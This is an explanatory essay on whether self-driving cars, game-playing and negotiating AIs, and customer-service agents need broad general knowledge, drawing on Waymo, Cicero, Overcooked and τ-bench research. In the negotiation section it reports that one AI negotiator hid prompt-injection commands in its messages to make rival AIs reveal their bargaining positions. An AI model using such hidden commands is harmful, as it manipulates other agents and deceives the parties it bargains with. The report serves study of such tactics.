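Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post, describes software with two routes from the sensors to a decision. The fast route uses an encoder to combine readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a list of objects and a more detailed numerical description of the scene. The slow route uses a vision-language model (VLM), which handles images and text together. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. Both routes feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

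Waymo uses a vehicle on fire to illustrate what the VLM adds. The lanes past it may be clear, so software that looks only for free space would drive on. The VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists rationales and text among the model's outputs, so it can produce reasons in words as well as labels.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives another example, in which a police officer is directing traffic by hand at a collision and the car has to work out what the officer wants. Knowing which lane the wreck is blocking helps the car tell whether a raised palm is meant for it or for oncoming drivers. The self-play studies would have represented the officer as a small box in the road, whereas the VLM gets the camera images and passes what Waymo calls semantic "hints" to the rest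 of the system.

The general model only gives hints, because it would drive badly. Waymo found that such models are too slow for moment-to-moment control of a car and, without help, are poor at judging where things are. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 13 metres in a second, so it can't wait for a model to finish reasoning before braking for a child. The fast route has to keep the car from hitting anyone in the meantime.

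A separate AI-based layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This protects against some bad hints, but a lawful, physically possible path can still be a mistake, like the one past the fire. And if an officer waves the car through a red light, the layer will wrongly block the move unless it also takes account of the officer.

Some developers have tied language more closely to driving. In 2024 the British company Wayve demonstrated LINGO-2, a single model that produces driving actions and a commentary on them. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has ten billion parameters and outputs a planned path and a written account of its reasoning. The text may help engineers find mistakes, though a plausible explanation may not give the real cause of a manoeuvre. Nvidia offers the model mainly as a teacher model for training smaller ones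 that will run in cars, and Waymo uses its own largest models in much the same way.

### Keeping the breadth out of the car

Waymo's largest models are too big to run on a vehicle. Waymo says it adapts its foundation model into three teacher models: one drives, one simulates traffic, and one, called the Critic, looks for bad driving. It then distils each teacher into a smaller student. The student in the car has the same structure as the foundation model, which suggests that it includes a compact version of the vision-language model. Distillation is meant to preserve the teacher's driving ability, but it may not preserve everything the teacher learned about fires.

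The simulator can supply broad experience without putting broad knowledge in the car. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. According to Waymo, most driving simulators are trained only on their developers' road recordings, which limits their experience. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's version can generate camera and lidar data for a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, or a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and engineers can change the scene by typing an instruction. A driving model trained in these scenes can learn to keep clear of a tornado without learning anything else about the weather.

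The generated scenes are probably weakest in how people behave. Ordinary videos show what floods and elephants look like from many angles, but they contain far fewer examples of people deciding how to treat an empty car stopped in front of them.

Passengers in Waymo's newer Ojai cars can also talk to Gemini directly. They can ask it to change the music, tell them about a building on the route, or have the car pull over (Gangwar, 2026, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*). But Gemini, the most broadly knowledgeable system in the car, can't control the car's movement or routing and has no access to real-time driving data. A request to pull over presumably reaches the driving software the same way a button press does.

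### Staying away, stopping and asking

A company can also limit how many rare cases its cars have to handle, most simply by choosing where they drive. Waymo operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It maps them in detail so the onboard computer can focus on changes such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign.

A car that can't decide what to do can stop, but it first has to notice that something is wrong and find a safe place to stop. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach a remote helper in time. However, a car that doesn't recognise a closed road won't stop or call for help before driving into it.

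In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty, or one for every 43 cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla gives its helpers more control, and told a senator's office that they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that when a Waymo car asks for help, it could count as reverting for a few tens of seconds to the level of automation that requires human supervision. On that view, some of the competence that people attribute to the car belongs to its helpers.

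Helpers are most useful when problems arise one at a time. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused many at once. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation from a person. By Waymo's account, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than helpers could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. If 700 cars send requests at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 helpers need five minutes to clear the queue. Such surges are a good reason to build more understanding into the car, even if helpers could supply it on an ordinary day.

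### The crash record

The combination of car, maps and helpers has a very good safety record on ordinary streets. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024).

| Crashes causing any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
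|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of the distance driven by passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. The figures for Waymo's own cars include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

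In a separate comparison, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, read the reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

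Robotaxis also have an advantage in injury comparisons because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, they often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. The effect could be large, since Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. But empty seats don't protect pedestrians, and pedestrian injuries show one of the largest reductions.

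That result bears on the dispute over how often a car needs broad understanding to avoid a crash. On the streets where Waymo operates, crashes caused by a lack of such understanding must be rarer than the crashes from human lapses that its cars avoid. But the figures are for cars that had the VLM and the helpers as well as the fast route, so they don't show how a car without that support would do. They also don't show that the cars are good at reading intentions, since a driver who never gets drowsy or looks at a phone could avoid hitting many pedestrians just by reacting promptly.

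### Failures that cause no crash

Crash statistics leave out most of the mistakes that have got Waymo into trouble. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars could pass a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arms out, even after slowing or stopping for it. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the software update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

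In the case where a remote helper gave the wrong answer, the car had asked a simple question. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the Waymo car had stopped and asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then drove past the bus. A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, including several driven by people. Obeying the rule required seeing the signals correctly and staying stopped, without any need to understand the children's intentions.

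Waymo's trouble on freeways is better evidence that robotaxis need broad understanding. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Paoletto reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, without a collision or injury. Another had tried to get past police running a traffic break on Highway 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them, usually so that somebody can clear the road ahead. Anyone who understands that purpose can see that overtaking the police would defeat it.

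With hindsight, an engineer could write a rule against almost every failure, such as overtaking police cars in a traffic break or entering a closed lane. In an open setting, it is hard to have the rule before the failure happens, and even afterwards it may be hard to make one work. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo has since paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

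These failures also count against the idea that broad knowledge is enough. A model trained using Gemini almost certainly has information about roadworks. That information may have reached the decoder too late, the decoder may have given it too little weight, or distillation may have lost it. More general knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix any of these problems.

### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

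Early doubts about self-driving cars were often about whether they could read people. In an essay for Quartz, the technical head of Perceptive Automata, a company making software for such cars, described filming a quiet junction near Harvard. Thirty seconds of film contained more than 45 moments when one person seemed to judge what was in another's mind, for example that a driver was not going to yield. The writer called computers "hopeless" at this, but proposed a fairly narrow remedy, which was to study human behaviour carefully and train vision models to reproduce people's judgements about one another.

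Toyota's researchers had similar doubts in about 2020. In Ross's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*, Gill Pratt called prediction by far the most problematic part of the job. Pratt's example was that a mother holding a child's hand at a red light will almost certainly wait, while two teenagers with skateboards may not. Pratt argued that we know this because we understand what it is to be a parent or a teenager. An engineer could train a network on that contrast, but would have to think of it first. Pratt described deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) as high-performance pattern matching, and doubted that more data would turn it into reasoning.

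Pratt expected driverless services to appear first in cities, at low speeds and within limits on where and when they could run. That forecast was good, but Pratt's doubt about deep learning has held up less well. Waymo did come to want more than patterns in driving data to handle unusual scenes, as Pratt's argument would suggest, but it turned to another deep-learning model, trained on much broader data.

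In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* (2018), Brooks attacked a suggestion attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that governments should ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around self-driving cars, instead of expecting the cars to cope with someone on a pogo stick. Brooks thought society was more likely to fence the cars off, as airports do with driverless trains, than to accept poor safety from them. Brooks also expected that cities and people would have to adapt, which would take decades.

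Brooks was right that the industry's target dates, around 2020, were far too optimistic. Waymo's cars also stay within chosen areas, but people walk and cycle freely there, which Brooks's comparison with airport trains did not anticipate. The cars reached their current record without cities being rebuilt, but they may still need the slow change Brooks predicted before they can operate everywhere else.

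### Helpful or necessary?

Waymo's use of a general model doesn't prove that driving requires one. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about three years before Google released Gemini, so robotaxis could already carry passengers among pedestrians without such a model, at least in a chosen area and with human help.

It is harder to judge whether the VLM makes the cars noticeably better. Waymo's posts give examples, such as the fire and the officer, but no comparison of the same car with and without the VLM. Crash rates don't settle the question either. The IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes for 2021 to 2024, which is close to Waymo's own figure of 82% up to June 2026, although the methods differ and the service grew a great deal in between. A model meant for rare scenes might prevent many wrong turns and calls for help without changing the injury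 rate much.

The evidence that general models are convenient is stronger. Waymo and Google have the same parent company, so Waymo has unusually easy access to Google's Gemini and Genie models. Waymo also says that its older approach, with separate modules for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, became impossible to maintain at scale, and that it now prefers fewer and larger models. That is a reason to build bigger driving models, but not by itself a reason to give them knowledge of anything except driving. Waymo still describes these models as specialised.

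A direct test would replay the strangest scenes from Waymo's 271 million miles in its simulator, with and without the VLM's hints, and count the wrong decisions and requests for help. It would also need a third version of the car that replaced the VLM with more driving data and hand-written rules. If that version did as well as the one with the hints but cost more to develop, the advantage of using Gemini would be lower development costs, and a regulator who wanted to keep robotaxis narrow could ask companies to pay the difference.

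## Can an AI negotiate with people by strategy alone?

A robotaxi that can't tell what a pedestrian intends to do can slow down and wait. Waiting helps a bargaining system much less, because the system needs the other side to agree. But it may not need to understand the other side, since in some contests a good enough strategy works against anyone.

### Strategies that work against anyone

These contests are two-player zero-sum games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, without knowing anything about them. But that includes an opponent who always plays rock, so modeling the opponent would still help. In more complicated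 games, people make losing moves, and an equilibrium player benefits from them without having to predict them.

Bargaining isn't zero-sum, even over a single price. Suppose a seller would take anything above £60 for a table and a buyer would pay up to £100. Each names a price once, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Any price from £60 to £100 is then an equilibrium. For instance, if the seller names £90, the buyer's best response is to name £90 too. An AI seller trained with copies of itself might settle on £90 and always make a sale in training, but then lose human customers who expect to split the difference at £80.

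A person's mistakes can also help an AI that competes with them but hurt one that depends on their cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it counts on the person's help to earn 8 points, but gets only 1 if the person makes a mistake.

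The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map. They must form temporary alliances to make progress, although only one can win. Researchers often use a version without messages, and there is also a two-player variant. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI called DORA, trained to play both by self-play without human data. DORA later played against people in a tournament of the seven-player game.

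| DORA's opponents | DORA's average score | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| One top human player | 78% | 50% |
| Six copies of an AI that used human data | 11% | 14% |
| Six copies of DORA from a separate training run | 3–8% | 14% |
| Six people | 13% | 14% |

DORA did badly even when it played with agents from another run of its own training program, so human error can't be the whole explanation. Each run seems to have produced its own conventions, such as which of two allies attacks and which supports. Even in the two-player version, training only approximates an equilibrium because the game is so large, and a program trained specifically to beat DORA won at least 85% of the time.

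*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the tournament, which had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with one AI and six people. DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. A new AI, Diplodocus, came first with an average score of 27%. The error margins are too wide to show that it was better than the best people, but it was clearly better than DORA. Diplodocus also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human play, like the one later used for driving. It therefore needed information about how people usually move in Diplomacy, but not about anything outside the game.

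### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. AI cooks trained with copies of themselves did very well together but poorly with people. In one kitchen, the AI cook used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, the AI cook would only walk round the counter in one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

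Another AI cook practised with a model of human players, a network of fewer than 10,000 parameters trained to imitate about eight recorded games in each kitchen. In a study with 60 people, this cook outscored cooks trained with other AIs in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. A crude model of people was therefore useful, although the researchers had helped it by choosing its inputs, such as the distance to the nearest onion.

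Carroll and colleagues doubted that the AI cook only needed practice in more varied situations, whether or not they involved anything like a person, but suggested that an AI trained to work in any kitchen might learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) later tested a version of this idea in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a group of AI cooks by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, and kept copies from early, middle and late in training so that some were less skilled. A new cook then practised with all of them while learning to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does.

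The new cook trained without human data and had never seen the two test kitchens. It still scored higher with 73 people than five rival systems did, and the people rated it the most adaptable. Its network also learned to represent its partner's skill. The study shows that human data isn't essential in this game. It doesn't show that variety is better than human data, because none of the rivals had trained with a model of people.

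Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave an AI cook an explicit but very limited model of its partner's intentions, a list of 44 things the partner might be about to do, such as taking an onion from the pile. They sorted simulated practice partners into a few groups with similar habits and trained a specialist cook for each. During a game, the system estimates a new partner's intentions, works out which group the partner most resembles and switches to the matching specialist. In tests, where the partners were also simulated, this did at least as well as a single all-purpose cook in six of seven kitchens, and shortening the list to 11 or even 6 intentions made little difference to the average score.

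Ni and colleagues also give an example of how an AI can learn a stranger's conventions. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D, and the other guesses the number. There are 24 possible codes. A guesser who sticks to the code it learned with an old partner will be right only a quarter of the time, on average, with a new partner who uses a random code. But the players learn the right answer after each round, so a guesser who pays attention can work out the new code within a few rounds. The guesser needs to know only that the partner is using one of the 24 codes.

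A short list fails when people want something that isn't on it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game that also has tomatoes. Onion soup is the quickest way to score, so an AI trained only to score points makes nothing else. When its human partner dislikes onions and is making tomato soup, the AI ruins the soup. The researchers propose including partners with such preferences in training, but someone has to think of the preferences first.

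### Cicero's two halves

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk privately in pairs before every turn and then submit their orders at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI to play this version at human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined a planner with a language model.

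The planner predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversation. A network trained to imitate people supplied τ(*a*), the probability that a human player would choose action *a* after such a conversation. A second network, trained by self-play with the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus, helped to estimate *Q*(*a*), how well the action would turn out for that player. The planner combined them as

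P(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where a larger λ gives more weight to imitation. Suppose England promises to withdraw its fleet, and people who say this withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. If attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack is about 22% with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1 and almost 100% with λ = 0.01. Cicero thus didn't need to judge whether a message was a lie, because it trusted promises less when breaking them would pay. The real calculation repeated this step many times, since each player's best action depends on what the others do. Cicero then chose a good reply to the predicted moves.

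Meta started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on text from the internet and trained it further on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. Software labeled each message with the moves that the sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation ended there. During play, the planner supplied the intended moves, and the language model wrote a message to match. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model would write a message asking Italy for support. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Before filtering, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that received neither the plan nor the state of the board.

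In one test, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. Its next move depended on England's reply. If England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back as promised. If England replied angrily, Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defences in place. If England demanded that Cicero also leave two other territories, Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies there, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

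Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who weren't told it was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's language model was about 4,000 times larger than the network that Cornelisse and colleagues trained to drive, and had learned from much broader data. But Cicero used this breadth mainly to read and write messages. Its planner used what people said only to estimate the probabilities of moves on a known board. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only how messages would affect the current turn, not how they might affect a relationship over the whole game.

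### How much did the talking help?

Cicero's victories don't show whether it won by negotiating well or by moving its pieces well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

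To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before any talking began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people, compared with 21.1% for people persuading each other.

Distrust may partly explain this difference. Unlike the league players, these people knew that an AI was taking part, and they became fairly good at spotting it. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. They also lied to Cicero more, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. A human player might have had just as much trouble persuading them if everyone had believed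 that player was a machine.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven players could send messages, which were either ordinary conversation, only the parts of a conversation about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of communication gained a player 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. But the copies share habits and may coordinate well without talking, as DORA's did. People don't share those habits and may refuse to work with a player who never replies. A better test would have a silent Cicero play against people who can talk.

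Even if Cicero won mostly through strategy, its strategy contained a model of human play. DORA's results suggest that without such a model, Cicero would have struggled to work with its human allies.

### Bargaining in open language

Companies already use software to bargain for them. In 2022, for example, Walmart adopted a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not handle one by one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on what makes such software succeed. The researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator, then had every negotiator bargain with every other, about 120,000 times in all. One scenario was about the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues,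 so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

Another AI model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm negotiators reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the scenarios with several issues. But they got less than colder negotiators from the deals they reached. Dominant negotiators got more for themselves from each deal, but the two sides gained less in total. This fits the point about the £60 table, since a negotiator who pushes for the best price risks losing the sale.

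The best all-round instructions told the AI to prepare before it said anything, by ranking its goals, setting a walk-away price, considering what the other side might want and comparing several strategies. This AI reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked above at least 90% of its competitors on its own gains, the joint gains and the other side's satisfaction. The negotiator that took the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made other AIs reveal their bargaining positions. That negotiator was among the worst at satisfying the other side, and its trick would be useless against a person.

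The links with warmth and dominance are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. To address this, *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting an AI's warmth and dominance to fixed levels while keeping everything else the same. The competition also provides little evidence about how much knowledge bargaining requires, because every negotiator used GPT-4o-mini, a model that is small by current standards but still broadly trained. The instructions changed only how the model used its knowledge.

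There is less evidence on bargaining with people. In one part of the competition, still under way when Vaccaro and colleagues wrote, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the AIs. People's satisfaction correlated moderately (0.54) with that of AI counterparts, so some of the results about warmth may carry over. *PieArena* (2026) had students on a negotiation course bargain with AI agents. They reached a deal in 92% of 89 sessions in which a student was selling to an AI, and in 93% of 55 sessions about a job offer. Language models can therefore carry a negotiation with a person through to a deal. But the deal rate doesn't show who got the better terms. The students were also doing coursework, so they may have been keener to finish than a real seller would be.

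An AI's user can also do some of the work of understanding the other side. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in live three-person bargaining games. A coach comments on an offer its user has already drafted, so the user can take into account things the AI doesn't know about, whereas a delegate bargains without that help.

### Issues that nobody listed

Negotiating over several issues doesn't by itself require broad knowledge. Suppose repainting a flat would cost the landlord £200 and be worth £500 to the tenant, while a longer lease would be worth £600 to the landlord and cost the tenant £100. If they agree to both, each is £400 better off. With five issues and four options for each, there are 1,024 possible agreements, and a simple program could check them all. The program would have to estimate what each option is worth to the tenant, but it could learn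 a lot from which offers the tenant rejects.

Now suppose the tenant asks to keep a piano in the shared hallway. The landlord's software needs information about pianos and hallways to answer sensibly, such as that a piano could block a fire exit and annoy the neighbours. It might turn the request into a better deal by suggesting the ground-floor flat instead, or by offering to store the piano in return for a longer lease. The next tenant may ask about a dog or a home business. The premise that modelling intentions requires broad models of the world is much more plausible here than in Overcooked or Diplomacy, where the system is always given the possible actions and the definition of winning.

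The tenant can make this easier by explaining what they want, which pedestrians rarely do for cars. But tenants have a reason to exaggerate, and judging whether a piano matters as much as a tenant says takes some knowledge of pianos and the people who play them.

A company could keep its AI negotiator narrow by restricting it to a list of issues and passing any other request to staff. This restriction might matter very little for routine supply contracts with a few standard terms, but in a merger or a divorce settlement, most of the discussion may be about unlisted issues. To measure the effect, researchers could have people negotiate with two AI systems, one limited to a list and the other built on a general model. People could raise any issue with either system, and the researchers would compare how many deals each reached and how much both sides gained.

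## Why do customer-service systems run on general language models?

A company with thousands of customers a day will sometimes get a request as unexpected as the tenant's piano, but most requests are routine. Engineers designed older customer-service programs for the routine ones. Such a program sorts each message into one of a fixed list of request types, called intents, and then follows a script. If it classifies a message as "lost card", for example, it asks which card, blocks it and offers a replacement.

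This design struggles when a customer writes, "My wallet's gone, there's a payment I don't recognise and I fly to Lisbon tomorrow." The message contains at least three requests, and the program has to pick one. It also struggles with "it's happened again", which fits no intent without the earlier conversation, and with a question about a fault that first appeared this morning. Writing more scripts is a poor remedy for mixed requests, because a program with 29 intents has 406 possible pairs. Running two existing scripts in a row is often wrong too, since the traveller, for instance, doesn't want the new card sent home.

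### Replacing the script

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compares a scripted program with a language model at the technology company T-Tech. The program had 29 intents and 20 scripted scenarios for questions about a scheme that pays customers for referring friends.

The model works without a script. It has written instructions, the scheme's rules and a searchable set of 12 company documents. It also has seven read-only tools, such as one for looking up a customer's applications. After each message it can look something up, answer, ask a question or hand the customer over to a person. T-Tech randomly assigned conversations to the two systems for eight days, about 17,500 to each.

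| | Scripted program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Some conversations close because the customer gives up, not because the problem is solved. But if the model had mostly been better at making people give up, more of them would probably have come back, and fewer did. The model roughly halved the share of conversations that needed staff, though the scripted program, which had no general capability, had already closed nearly two thirds of all conversations.

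Language models also help with vague requests because they can ask clarifying questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a model that questions worried customers before deciding where to send them. In tests with invented cases, it routed customers up to 30.6% more accurately than the older system.

### Simulated customers

Researchers usually measure this kind of work with *τ-bench* (2024) or one of its successors. One language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. The model under test plays the company's agent, which can use a database and must follow a policy. The test then checks whether the database is in the right state, so an agent that grants a forbidden refund fails even if it was pleasant to the customer. The first version covered a shop and an airline, and later ones added telephone support and banking.

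Scores have risen quickly. The best system on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard scored 56% in 2025. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 91% of airline tasks, 85% of retail tasks and 99% of telephone-support tasks in a Japanese version. The two airline scores aren't directly comparable, partly because Yano and colleagues repaired about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks, which had been impossible or had no single right answer.

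Yano and colleagues also found a scoring fault that can make a small model look more capable than it is. The original test discarded attempts in which the agent repeatedly returned an empty reply. A model with four billion parameters therefore scored 93% on the airline tasks, although half of its attempts had ended this way. Counting those attempts as failures lowered its score to 29%.

With that fault corrected, they compared models on 80 retail tasks that needed no repair, in English and in Japanese.

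| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 90% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 72% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 53% | 5% |

In English, the 27-billion-parameter model does nearly as well as one 15 times its size, so the work doesn't seem to require the largest models. Smaller models do worse, and their performance drops much faster in Japanese. The shop and its rules are essentially the same in both languages, so a good part of what the small models lack may be command of Japanese. But some of the difference may come from the test itself, because in Japanese an instruction about data formats makes certain models reply in computer notation more often, and the simulated customers follow their own instructions less faithfully.

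Banking is harder. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent works for an invented bank with 698 documents, and an average task depends on about 19 of them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions mean that the agent should cancel it. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%. Newer models do better, with Qwen3.8 Max leading Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%.

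The bank is fictional, so general knowledge could not supply its rules. The models had to read the rules and apply them in the right order, which takes skill more than broad knowledge. Many failures in voice calls have little to do with understanding the customer. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks over noisy lines, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before replying. The most common obstacle was the identity check, where mishearing one letter of a name or email address could make every later step fail.

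Simulated customers are also only a rough substitute for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that people playing the customer in *τ-bench* tasks behaved differently from the models that usually play that role.

### Annoyed customers and rehired staff

Real customers get annoyed, and a large experiment at the online marketplace Taobao shows how much this matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 680,676 chats from August 2024. Alibaba, which owns Taobao, let its new AI agent handle only standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and had a staff member supervise each chat it handled. The agent shortened the chats and made little difference to how often customers had to come back, but customers rated these chats much lower.

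When monitoring software called staff into a chat because the AI couldn't handle the problem, they could rescue the conversation. They did worse, and put in less effort, when it called them in because the customer was already frustrated. Supervisors who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, limited the damage. So a service agent seems to need some ability to notice when a customer is losing patience, although a fairly narrow model might learn that from past chats.

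More recent systems come closer to human staff. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The agent raised the share of customers who managed without staff by 37 percentage points over earlier versions, and its satisfaction score was 10 points below that of expert staff. But some customers still want a person. In a trial in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a redesigned assistant offered to connect customers to a person in 2.5% of its replies, down from 9.6%, but the share of customers who ended up with one hardly changed, at just over 8%.

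Some companies cut staff before learning how much of this demand would remain. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, about two thirds of its service chats and the work of 700 full-time employees. By 2025 it was recruiting customer-service staff again, and its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, 2026). Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 planned job cuts after it introduced an AI service system and calls to its staff rose (Huxiu, *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了*, 2026).

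Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are. They are also ambiguous evidence about capability, because Klarna wanted customers to always be able to reach a human, and some customers would want that however competent the software was.

### Specialised models with general ancestors

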